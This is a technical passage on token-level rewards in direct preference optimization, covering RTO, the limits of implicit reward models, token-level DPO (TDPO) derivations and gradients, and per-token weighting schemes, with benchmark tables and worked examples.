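A theorem in the paper shows why token rewards could help. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of length $H$, a learner given only total scores may have to try all $A^H$ responses, whereas one given token rewards can discard every response that starts with a bad prefix. For example, with two tokens, three positions and a best response whose probability is at least one half, four trials are enough instead of eight. But the theorem assumes exact token rewards, and DPO provides only estimates.

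Zhong and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores and style-controlled Arena-Hard scores. The last three rows are variants of RTO that distribute the reward differently.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |
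| Token rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| All rewards moved to the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| DPO rewards cancelled out at the last token | 27.52 | 19.2 |

RTO also matched PPO's final performance with about an eighth of the data. The comparison is imperfect because PPO used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO used a 1-billion-parameter one alongside the DPO scores. SimPO, which needs no reinforcement learning, scored 25.46 on AlpacaEval 2, close to RTO's score, but only 14.5 on Arena-Hard.

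The variant that moves all rewards to the last token keeps every total the same but loses most of the benefit, so the placement of the reward matters. Coarser placement still keeps much of the benefit. Rewards at the ends of sentences recovered a little under half of the difference on AlpacaEval 2 and about four fifths of it on Arena-Hard.

In the last row, the sum of all the DPO rewards is subtracted at the final token, so each response's total reward equals the ordinary reward model's score. This is potential-based shaping, with the sum of the implicit rewards so far as the potential. The optimal policy is therefore the same as without the DPO rewards, and the good results must come from PPO finding it more easily. Errors in the DPO rewards can slow training, but they can't change the optimal policy. RTO's success thus shows that these rewards carry some information about where a response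 goes right or wrong, but not that they reliably identify the decisive token.

### How well the sum ranks responses

An explicit reward model is an alternative to adding up log-ratios. It replaces the language model's output layer with one that maps the internal representation of the finished response to a single number. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same pairs and with the same loss. They measured how often each gave the chosen response the higher score.

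| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

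The implicit models did worse than explicit models on familiar content with unfamiliar wording. One trained on mathematics scored barely above chance on mathematics from a different benchmark. On an unfamiliar subject, the implicit models did as well as explicit models or better.

Razin and colleagues explained the weakness by analyzing a single training step. Suppose the chosen response to a question is "Yes" and the rejected one is "No". The step raises an explicit model's score for any response whose internal representation resembles that of "Yes", which normally includes "Sure". In an implicit model, the step raises the probability of the token "Yes", which can lower the probability of "Sure" because the probabilities at a prefix must add up to one. They proved that, in a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed internal representations, an implicit model's accuracy on tokens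 absent from training stays at exactly 50%.

In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as chosen, and four that disagreed. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the implicit models' rankings of paraphrases in the wrong direction.

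They also found evidence against a rival explanation, that an implicit model has the harder job because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Implicit models identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for explicit models. The implicit models couldn't produce a single valid route, so learning to recognize good answers evidently did not depend on learning to write them.

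All of these tests scored complete responses, so they are direct evidence against using the implicit reward to rank responses but only indirect evidence against using it to locate errors. If the total reward depends heavily on particular wordings, some of the largest token scores probably reflect wording too.

### How well single scores locate the decisive token

In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined the scores of individual tokens and judged them less favourably than Rafailov and colleagues did. In both the chosen and the rejected solution to a school mathematics problem, the DPO scores were highest on line breaks rather than on the numbers that decided whether the answer was right. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one UltraFeedback pair, DPO gave less reward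 to the critical phrase "descending order" than a modified version of DPO did.

These examples are also hand-picked, and they come from papers that propose a competing method. Chen and colleagues also rescaled the scores in each example to average zero, so if training slightly lowers the probability of most tokens, a line break whose probability did not change will appear to have a high reward.

The two sets of examples are also compatible. Rafailov and colleagues compared nearly identical summaries, so a quirk such as a high score on every line break appears in both and cancels out. Chen and colleagues compared tokens within one answer, where the quirk still affects the comparison. It also affects a loss that ranks the tokens of a single response by their implicit reward.

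An alternative, the Q-function reward model (Q-RM), is a separate network that scores each token by its logit, the raw number a model computes before converting to probabilities. Training uses no reference model and raises the average logit of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. The derivation drops a normalizing term at each token, which is justified only if the model is almost certain of every next token.

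Chen and colleagues tested the scores by using them to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. They built the reward models on Llama-3-70B-Instruct and trained with both PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. The mathematics figure is the average percentage of problems solved at the first attempt on the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, and the chat figure is the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score.

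| Source of reward | Mathematics, PPO | Mathematics, REINFORCE | Chat, PPO | Chat, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 46.74 | 48.58 | 24.33 | 26.53 |
| DPO's implicit token reward | 48.03 | 47.55 | 25.76 | 24.51 |
| Q-RM | 52.59 | 53.28 | 26.05 | 27.07 |

DPO's token scores did better than a single score per response with PPO but worse with REINFORCE. In mathematics, neither version matched plain DPO's 48.98, so the extra stage of training did not help. This result is much weaker than RTO's, perhaps because RTO also kept an ordinary reward for the whole response. Q-RM's advantage is clear in mathematics but only 0.3 points in chat with PPO.

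Q-RM was nevertheless worse at ranking whole responses. On RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models, DPO's implicit reward was more accurate in all four categories, by 1.8 to 6.4 points. Accuracy on whole responses is therefore a poor guide to how useful the token scores are for training.

Locating errors became a goal in itself with process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) proposed a way to get such a model without labeling individual steps. It trains a log-ratio on complete solutions marked right or wrong, then uses that log-ratio to score each step or token. In theory this works if the log-ratio gives the correct total for every possible solution. But training covers only some solutions, and its loss, like the DPO loss, depends only on their totals.

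Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, measured how much this hurts performance. They kept the log-ratio but trained its running total at every prefix, divided by the prefix's length, to predict whether the finished solution would be correct. They compared this prefix-value training with DPO and the cheap process reward model on Qwen3-0.6B, using two tests. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the wrong step in a mathematical solution, and best-of-N selection tests whether it can pick the best of several complete solutions.

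| Training | Finding wrong steps (F1) | Picking the best solution (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| Right/wrong labels on complete solutions | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Right/wrong labels applied at every prefix | 39.1 | 28.1 |

The new target raised the score for finding wrong steps by 11 points over DPO, but accuracy in picking solutions by only 3. A policy trained on these scores with reinforcement learning also did better, reaching 16.3, compared with 14.0 using DPO's scores. Since the formula for the score was the same, most of DPO's difficulty in locating errors here seems to come from a loss that depends only on the total. Some of it may come from formatting, because the solutions in ProcessBench are laid out differently from those in the training data. Gao and colleagues see this as the same sensitivity to surface features that Razin and colleagues described.

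## Adding a sequential KL term to the loss

At each prefix in a preference pair, the DPO loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that comes next, so training can shift probability among the other tokens without changing the loss. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng and colleagues added a term, built from sequential KLs, that responds to such shifts. They wanted to correct an imbalance they saw when training a model with DPO to write positive film reviews, where the sequential KL grew faster along rejected responses than along chosen ones.

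The method, token-level DPO (TDPO), has two versions. TDPO1 follows from a derivation. TDPO2, the default in the published code, alters TDPO1's gradient by hand.

### A one-step objective

At each prefix $s$ in the data, TDPO looks for the next-token distribution that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

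Here $A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,z)$ is the reference model's advantage for token $z$, calculated as if the reference model writes the rest of the response. The penalty is a reverse KL, as in RLHF.

The form comes from trust region policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Zeng and colleagues proved that if a new model's average advantage is at least zero at every prefix, its expected reward is at least as high as the reference model's. The solution of the one-step problem meets this condition because it scores at least as well as copying the reference model, which scores zero.

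That solution reweights the reference model, just as in DPO, but separately at each prefix:

$$\pi^*(z\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,z)/\beta\big)$$

Solving for the Q-value gives

$$Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

Each prefix now has its own partition function. Once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, their prefixes differ, so subtracting one response's reward from the other's no longer cancels these terms.

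### Bradley–Terry in advantages

TDPO removes them by expressing preferences in advantages. A token's reward is its advantage, plus the value of the current prefix, minus the value of the next. The values telescope as before, leaving only the value of the prompt, which cancels between the two responses:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t A(s^w_t,y_{w,t})-\sum_t A(s^l_t,y_{l,t})\Big)$$

This is another case of potential-based shaping, so it holds for any model's advantages. Zeng and colleagues equate it with the regret preference model, Knox and colleagues' earlier account of human choice.

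Now take the advantages of the reference model. The value of a prefix is the average Q-value over the reference model's next tokens, so

$$\begin{aligned}
A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,y_t)&=Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,y_t)-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,z)\big]\\
&=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s)}-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)}\right]\\
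&=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

At each prefix, the partition function is the same for every next token, so it equals its own average and cancels. This leaves the average log-ratio under the reference model, which is minus the forward KL.

Write $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ for the log-ratios of the whole chosen and rejected responses, and $K_w$ and $K_l$ for the sequential forward KL along each. Then

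$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w+K_w)-\beta(\Delta_l+K_l)\big)$$

The only penalty in the TDPO objective is a reverse KL, although Zeng and colleagues present the method as adding a forward KL constraint at each token. The forward KL appears because the derivation compares each token with the reference model's average choice. For the chosen response, it has a plus sign and acts as a bonus.

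### Why the full-horizon derivation has no extra term

*From r to Q* also starts from token rewards and a reverse KL penalty, but arrives at the ordinary DPO loss. The two derivations differ in their assumptions about the rest of the response. The full-horizon derivation assumes that the optimal model will write it and keep incurring KL penalties. The value $V^*(s)$ then both normalizes the policy at a prefix and enters the Q-value of the previous token, so the values telescope.

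In the one-step derivation, the normalizer is $\beta\log Z(s)$, but the value that enters the previous token's Q-value is $V_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)$, which is calculated as if the reference model will write everything that follows. The two differ by exactly $\beta$ times the forward KL, so this amount is left over at every prefix.

The two-token model from earlier, where only "A C" earns a reward of 2 and beta is 1, shows the difference. The reference model follows A with C half the time, so the Q-value of A is only 1. The one-step solution writes A with probability 0.731, compared with 0.807 for the full-horizon solution. Its log-ratio for "A C" is only 1.57 higher than for "B C", although the rewards differ by 2. The remaining 0.43 is the forward KL after A.

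The extra term belongs to a different optimal policy, so it doesn't correct a mistake in DPO. That policy, the one-step solution, is slightly worse on the objective RLHF maximizes, with an expected reward minus KL penalty of 0.937, compared with 0.954 for the full-horizon solution. TDPO therefore has to be justified by what the term does during training. *TGDPO* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports benchmark scores for TDPO very close to DPO's.

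The assumption about the rest of the response also determines when a method can ignore the partition functions. *Se-DPO*, which lets beta vary by position, drops them because they don't depend on the token chosen at that position. This reasoning works for comparing alternative tokens at one prefix, but the tokens of a response have different prefixes, each with its own partition function. The full-horizon derivation gives a better reason to drop them, since the values telescope even when beta varies.

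### TDPO1 and its gradient

Putting the trained model in place of $\pi^*$ gives the first loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO1}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)-\beta(K_l-K_w)\big)\Big]$$

Training lowers this loss by raising $\Delta_w$ and $K_w$ and lowering $\Delta_l$ and $K_l$, so the loss encourages divergence along the chosen response and restrains it along the rejected one.

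To make a written token more likely at a given prefix, DPO pushes that token's logit up by one minus its current probability and pushes every other token's logit down by that other token's current probability. The gradient of the forward KL with respect to each logit is the token's trained probability minus its reference probability, so raising the KL pushes up the logits of tokens that training has already made more likely and pushes down the logits of those it has made less likely.

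When TDPO1 adds the two, the trained probabilities cancel and only the reference probabilities remain. The table shows the direction in which training pushes each logit, before multiplying by beta and the pair's weight. It uses the three-token example from the background section, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and trained probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Written token | Loss | A | B | C |
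|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the chosen response | DPO or TDPO2 | +0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| A, in the chosen response | TDPO1 | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| C, in the rejected response | DPO | +0.70 | +0.20 | −0.90 |
| C, in the rejected response | TDPO2 with alpha 0.5 | +0.60 | +0.25 | −0.85 |
| C, in the rejected response | TDPO1 | +0.50 | +0.30 | −0.80 |

On the chosen response, TDPO1 pushes A harder than DPO does, even though A is already more likely than under the reference. The difference grows as the model becomes more certain. If training has raised the probability of a chosen token from 0.3 to 0.99, DPO's push has fallen to 0.01, while TDPO1's is still 0.7. Only the weight of the pair, which shrinks as the model learns to predict the preference, can then slow TDPO1 down. Zeng and colleagues describe this part of the gradient as speeding up training but increasing divergence.

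The effect on rejected responses is more useful. When DPO makes a rejected token less likely, it pushes up the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, so the tokens that are already most likely under the trained model gain most. TDPO1 instead pushes them up in proportion to their reference probabilities, which helps to preserve alternatives that are plausible under the reference model.

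### The stop-gradient and alpha in TDPO2

TDPO2 keeps the restraint on the rejected response and removes the encouragement on the chosen one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO2}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)-\alpha\beta(K_l-\mathrm{sg}(K_w))\big)\Big]$$

The stop-gradient, written sg, lets $K_w$ affect the value of the loss but passes no gradient through it. The gradient on a token of the chosen response therefore has the same direction as in DPO, but its size differs because $K_w$ still affects the weight of the pair. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the KL term. On the rejected response, the alternatives to each token gain according to $1-\alpha$ times their probability under the trained model plus $\alpha$ times their probability under the reference model. TDPO2 is the same as DPO when $\alpha = 0$. When $\alpha = 1$, its loss has the same value as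 TDPO1's but a different gradient on the chosen response.

Suppose a rejected response continues at a point where the reference model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.2, and training has reduced that probability to nearly zero. DPO barely pushes the token's logit back up, because the push is proportional to the token's current probability. TDPO2 with alpha at 0.5 pushes the logit up by 0.1. TDPO1 pushes it up by 0.2, but pushes it down by 0.2 at a similar point in the chosen response.

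Neither the stop-gradient nor alpha follows from the preference model, so TDPO2 is a heuristic that uses a term from the derivation. It also constrains the KL only along rejected responses in the data. The sequential forward KL equals the forward KL between whole responses when averaged over responses sampled from the reference model, but rejected responses are at best a skewed sample of these. Zeng and colleagues tried alpha at 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 on film reviews, found that higher values made it difficult to raise the reward, and settled on 0.5.

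### One pair under three losses

Suppose beta is 0.1, training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 nats and lowered that of the rejected one by 6, and their sequential forward KLs are 3 and 8, respectively. DPO's logit, the number inside the sigmoid, is 0.1 × (2 + 6) = 0.8. TDPO1 subtracts 0.1 × (8 − 3) = 0.5 from this, and TDPO2 with alpha at 0.5 subtracts 0.25.

| | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 |
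|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Predicted probability of the human choice | 0.690 | 0.574 | 0.634 |
| Gradient weight | 0.310 | 0.426 | 0.366 |
| Push on $\Delta_w$ | +0.031 | +0.043 | +0.037 |
| Push on $\Delta_l$ | −0.031 | −0.043 | −0.037 |
| Push on $K_w$ | none | +0.043 | none |
| Push on $K_l$ | none | −0.043 | −0.018 |

The gradient weight is one minus the predicted probability, and each push is beta times that weight, with a further factor of alpha for $K_l$ in TDPO2. Both versions of TDPO give this pair a lower predicted probability than DPO does, so they separate the two log-probabilities more strongly as well as restraining $K_l$. If the KLs stayed at 3 and 8, reaching a prediction of 0.9 would take a log-ratio gap of 22 nats under DPO, 24.5 under TDPO2 and 27 under TDPO1. For this pair, the KL term restrains $K_l$ but also raises the log-ratio gap needed for a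 given prediction, so its net effect on divergence has to be determined by experiment.

Little of this restraint remains once the model predicts the preference confidently, because the KL term's gradient is scaled by the same shrinking weight as the rest of the loss. If the chosen response has the larger sequential KL, the term raises the logit instead of lowering it, and the weight falls below DPO's.

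### Prefixes that both responses share

The two responses in every pair share at least one prefix, the prompt, and they share more if they begin with the same words. For example, if the responses are "The salary is $38,000" and "The salary is $250,000", each model's next-token distribution is the same for both up to and including the first token where the figures differ.

At these prefixes, DPO's log-ratios for the shared tokens cancel. In TDPO1 the KLs also cancel, in both value and gradient, so TDPO1 provides no more control over shared text than DPO. In TDPO2 the KLs cancel in value, but the stop-gradient blocks only the gradient of the chosen response's KL. The gradient of the rejected response's KL still pulls the model towards the reference at every shared prefix, with a strength of alpha times beta times the gradient weight.

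TDPO2 therefore acts as a forward KL penalty on shared text. This could matter a lot for minimal-edit pairs, which have long shared openings. But after the first edit, the prefixes differ even if the remaining words are identical, so the KLs no longer cancel exactly in either version.

### How the baseline determines the direction and sign

The forward KL in TDPO comes from using the reference model's average Q-value as the baseline. If we average over the optimal policy's next tokens instead, the advantage becomes

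$$\begin{aligned}
A(s,y_t)&=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s)}-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)}\right]\\
&=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s)}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The average log-ratio under $\pi^*$ is the reverse KL with a positive sign, so both the direction and the sign of the KL term change. If $R_w$ and $R_l$ are the sequential reverse KLs for the chosen and rejected responses, the logit is $\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)-\beta(R_w-R_l)$. Training therefore restrains divergence on the chosen response and encourages it on the rejected one, the opposite of TDPO1.

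This version also needs a different Q-value. The telescoping works only if the Q-values and the baseline describe the same model, so the Q-value must now be calculated with the optimal policy generating the rest of the response. Unlike the full-horizon policy's Q-value, it excludes the KL penalties on later tokens. In the two-token model, the three assumptions give three different policies. The table compares "A C" with "B C", whose rewards differ by 2.

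| Assumption about the rest of the response | Probability of A | Log-ratio gap | KL term | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference model writes it (TDPO1) | 0.731 | 1.57 | +0.43, forward | 0.937 |
| The optimal model writes it, counting later KL penalties (DPO) | 0.807 | 2.00 | none | 0.954 |
| The optimal model writes it, ignoring later KL penalties | 0.853 | 2.33 | −0.33, reverse | 0.947 |

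The loss in the main text of *TIS-DPO* matches the last row, with a weight added to every token. The appendix does take the baseline under the trained model, but the order of the KL arguments changes between lines, and the last formula has a forward KL with the sign meant for a reverse KL. *TIS-DPO* describes its method as TDPO with a weight for each token, but setting all the weights to one would not recover TDPO.

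The term had little effect. Removing it reduced the share of safe answers from a Llama-2 7B model from 96.7% to 95.3%. With every weight set to one, which leaves DPO plus the KL term, the share was 74.9%, compared with 74.4% for plain DPO.

Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, make a similar claim. Their method multiplies both the token log-ratios and the token KLs by masks, and they state that it becomes equivalent to TDPO when all the masks equal one. The printed loss does not. With masks of one, its logit is

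$$\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)-\beta(R_w-R_l)$$

which has the reverse KL and the opposite sign. If the reverse KLs in the worked pair were also 3 and 8, the logit would be 1.3, where TDPO1 gives 0.3.

The discrepancy comes from one line in the appendix. Christopoulou and colleagues correctly take the baseline under the reference model, as TDPO does, but then replace

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(z\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid s)}\right]$$

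with minus beta times the reverse KL. It equals plus beta times the forward KL. With that line corrected, masks of one give exactly TDPO1, so the claim holds for the derivation but not for the printed loss. Only the training code can show which version produced the results.

| Loss, with any weights or masks at one | KL | Effect on the chosen response's KL | Effect on the rejected response's KL |
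|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO1 | Forward | Raises it | Lowers it |
| TDPO2 | Forward | No gradient | Lowers it |
| TIS-DPO, main text | Reverse | Lowers it | Raises it |
| SparsePO, as printed | Reverse | Lowers it | Raises it |
| SparsePO, with the appendix corrected | Forward | Raises it | Lowers it |

### The cost of a full-vocabulary KL

DPO and TDPO both run two models on two responses, so most of the computation is the same, but they have to keep different data. DPO needs one log-probability per token from the reference model, so an engineer can compute these once, store them and remove the reference model from memory before training starts.

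TDPO needs the reference model's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a 500-token response requires 64 million probabilities, or 128 megabytes at two bytes each. Storing them for two responses to each of UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts would take about 16 terabytes, so in practice the reference model has to stay in memory throughout training.

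The published TDPO code also holds several arrays of this size in memory at once, including the trained model's log-probabilities and the reference model's probabilities and log-probabilities. At four bytes per number, each array takes about half a gigabyte for one pair of 500-token responses. Summing over only the reference model's most likely tokens would reduce memory use but would miss some changes among rare tokens.

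### Sequential KL in vision-language models

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, applied the TDPO2 term to models that describe images. These models often hallucinate objects that are not in the picture. CHiP adds three things to ordinary DPO: a preference for the original image over a noisy copy, extra weight on the segments where the two descriptions differ, and the sequential KL term. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 model on about 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset of hallucinated descriptions and their corrections, and removed the additions in turn. The table gives the percentage of responses with hallucinations on two benchmarks, Object HalBench and MMHal-Bench.

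| Training | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.03 | 43.75 |
| CHiP | 4.92 | 39.63 |
| Without the sequential KL term | 6.08 | 40.75 |
| Without the segment term | 8.55 | 40.63 |
| Without the segment and sequential KL terms | 9.76 | 41.71 |
| Without the image term | 9.19 | 42.40 |

The sequential KL term reduced the hallucination rate on Object HalBench by about 1.2 percentage points, with or without the segment term. The consistency is encouraging, but with 300 test cases the difference amounts to three or four responses. The segment term reduced the rate by more than 3.6 points in both comparisons.

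The term's effect is also unclear. Fu and colleagues print it as $\mathrm{sg}(\beta K_w)-\beta K_l$, which TDPO2 adds to the logit inside the sigmoid, but they add it directly to the loss with a weight of 0.1. Minimizing this loss would raise the KL on rejected responses, and since forward KL has no upper limit, the loss could fall without limit. The formula may be misprinted in the paper but correct in the code. Even with the sign corrected, the term would behave differently outside the sigmoid, because its pull towards the reference would no longer fade as the model learns the preference.

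A constant penalty of this kind can matter much more than TDPO's fading one. In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trained medical vision-language models with a preference loss that covers only the few words where two answers differ. A separate token-level penalty, a weighted mix of forward and reverse KL, keeps the models close to the reference. Removing it lowered Green Score, a measure of the accuracy of chest X-ray reports, by 22.28 points, roughly ten times the effect of any other design choice they tested. They chose the mix because forward KL alone preserved variety but reduced precision, while reverse KL alone led to repetitive answers. The effect is probably so large mainly because the narrow preference loss leaves most of each response otherwise unconstrained.

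## What a per-token weight does

Many token-level methods put a number in front of each token log-ratio in the DPO loss. If $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio of token $t$ and $\omega_t$ is its weight, the general weighted loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t\in y_w}\omega_t\,\ell_t-\beta\sum_{t\in y_l}\omega_t\,\ell_t\Big)\right]$$

If every weight is one, this is DPO. Otherwise each token has its own coefficient, $\beta\omega_t$, which we can interpret in two ways. In the RLHF objective, beta sets the penalty for diverging from the reference model, so a token with a larger coefficient should stay closer to that model. But in the gradient of the loss, the coefficient multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability, so increasing it should move the token further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes a similar double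 role for ordinary beta, which is both the coefficient on the KL penalty and the scale that converts log-ratios into predicted preferences.

### Letting beta depend on the prefix

Suppose the penalty per nat of divergence is $\beta(s)$, which may differ at every prefix $s$. The goal is to maximize the expected value of

$$\sum_t\left[r(s_t,a_t)-\beta(s_t)\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right]$$

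The backward recursion that Rafailov and colleagues used for a constant beta still works:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^*(s_t,a_t)&=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta(s_t)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})\\
V^*(s_t)&=\beta(s_t)\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta(s_t)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line solves the problem of choosing one token at one prefix. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) proves that this smoothed maximum equals the highest achievable value of average return minus the KL penalty. The identity concerns a single state, so beta can differ between prefixes.

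The optimal policy satisfies $\beta(s_t)\log\pi^*=Q^*-V^*$. Solving for the reward and adding up the tokens gives

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t\beta(s_t)\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V^*(s_0)$$

The values telescope as before, and the prompt's value cancels between the two responses. The weighted loss is therefore as well justified as DPO if $\beta\omega_t=\beta(s_t)$, which requires the weight to be positive and depend only on the prefix.

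Suppose that in the two-token model from earlier, where only "A C" earns a reward of 2, beta is 1 at the prompt and 0.5 after A. The optimal model writes A with probability 0.841 and then C with probability 0.982. The weighted log-ratios add up to 0.857 for "A C" and −1.143 for "B C", a difference of exactly 2, which matches the difference in reward. Without the weights, the difference would be 2.34.

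Models of how travellers choose a route, road by road, have a similar structure. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) let the entropy term in such a model depend on the state and still derived recursive formulas for the choice probabilities. But according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), the usual telescoping formula for a whole path does not carry over unchanged when the scale varies. This is because a path's log-likelihood adds up unweighted log-probabilities, so each state's value enters once divided by its own scale and once by the previous state's scale, as shown in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025). The preference loss avoids this problem by multiplying each log-ratio by its own beta before adding.

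### Weights that depend on more than the prefix

A weight computed only from the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution would satisfy the condition, because that entropy depends only on the prefix. Most published weights use more information.

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, set the weight to zero for about 50 very common token types, such as commas and "the", and to one for all others. This weight, which they call Anisotropic DPO (ADPO), depends on the current token. If the penalty for token $a$ at prefix $s$ is a positive number $\beta(s,a)$, the optimal policy satisfies

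$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta(s_t,a_t)\,\ell_t+V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t+1})+\Big(\beta(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}\big[\beta(s_t,a)\big]\Big)$$

The last bracket is the written token's coefficient minus the average coefficient at that prefix, and it doesn't telescope. For example, if the optimal model writes A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and their coefficients are 0.2 and 0.05, the average coefficient is 0.155. Writing A leaves 0.045 uncancelled and writing B leaves −0.105.

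These remainders average zero over the optimal model's own responses, but they can be large in a single response. For a 400-token response, with beta at 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 among the weights at each prefix, their sum would typically be about 1 in magnitude, while a prediction of 0.9 requires a logit of 2.2. The formula doesn't cover ADPO's zero weights, because a token with zero weight can become more likely without any penalty.

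If the weight depends on later tokens, the paired response or which response won, the same prefix can have two different betas, so there is no single objective for one policy to maximize. Suppose beta in the two-token model is 1 throughout the chosen response and 0.5 throughout the rejected one. The value of the prompt is 0.95 for a beta of 1 and 1.33 for a beta of 0.5. Subtracting the second from the first leaves −0.38, compared with a total reward difference of 2. The two betas also have different optimal policies.

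*TIS-DPO* estimates a score for each token and limits it to between −0.5 and 1.5. The token's weight is the exponential of the score in a chosen response and the exponential of minus the score in a rejected one, so a token with the highest score has a weight of 4.48 if its response won and 0.22 if it lost. When two responses share an opening, its log-ratios cancel in DPO. *TIS-DPO* weights the shared tokens differently in each response, so their log-ratios no longer cancel and the loss trains the model on words that cannot explain the preference.

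*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) leaves the chosen response unweighted and reduces the weight of a rejected token if penalizing it would interfere with learning good answers. It measures this interference by comparing the token's gradient with that of the paired chosen response and with the average gradient of all chosen responses. It then divides each token's score by the largest score in the rejected response, so each weight also depends on later tokens.

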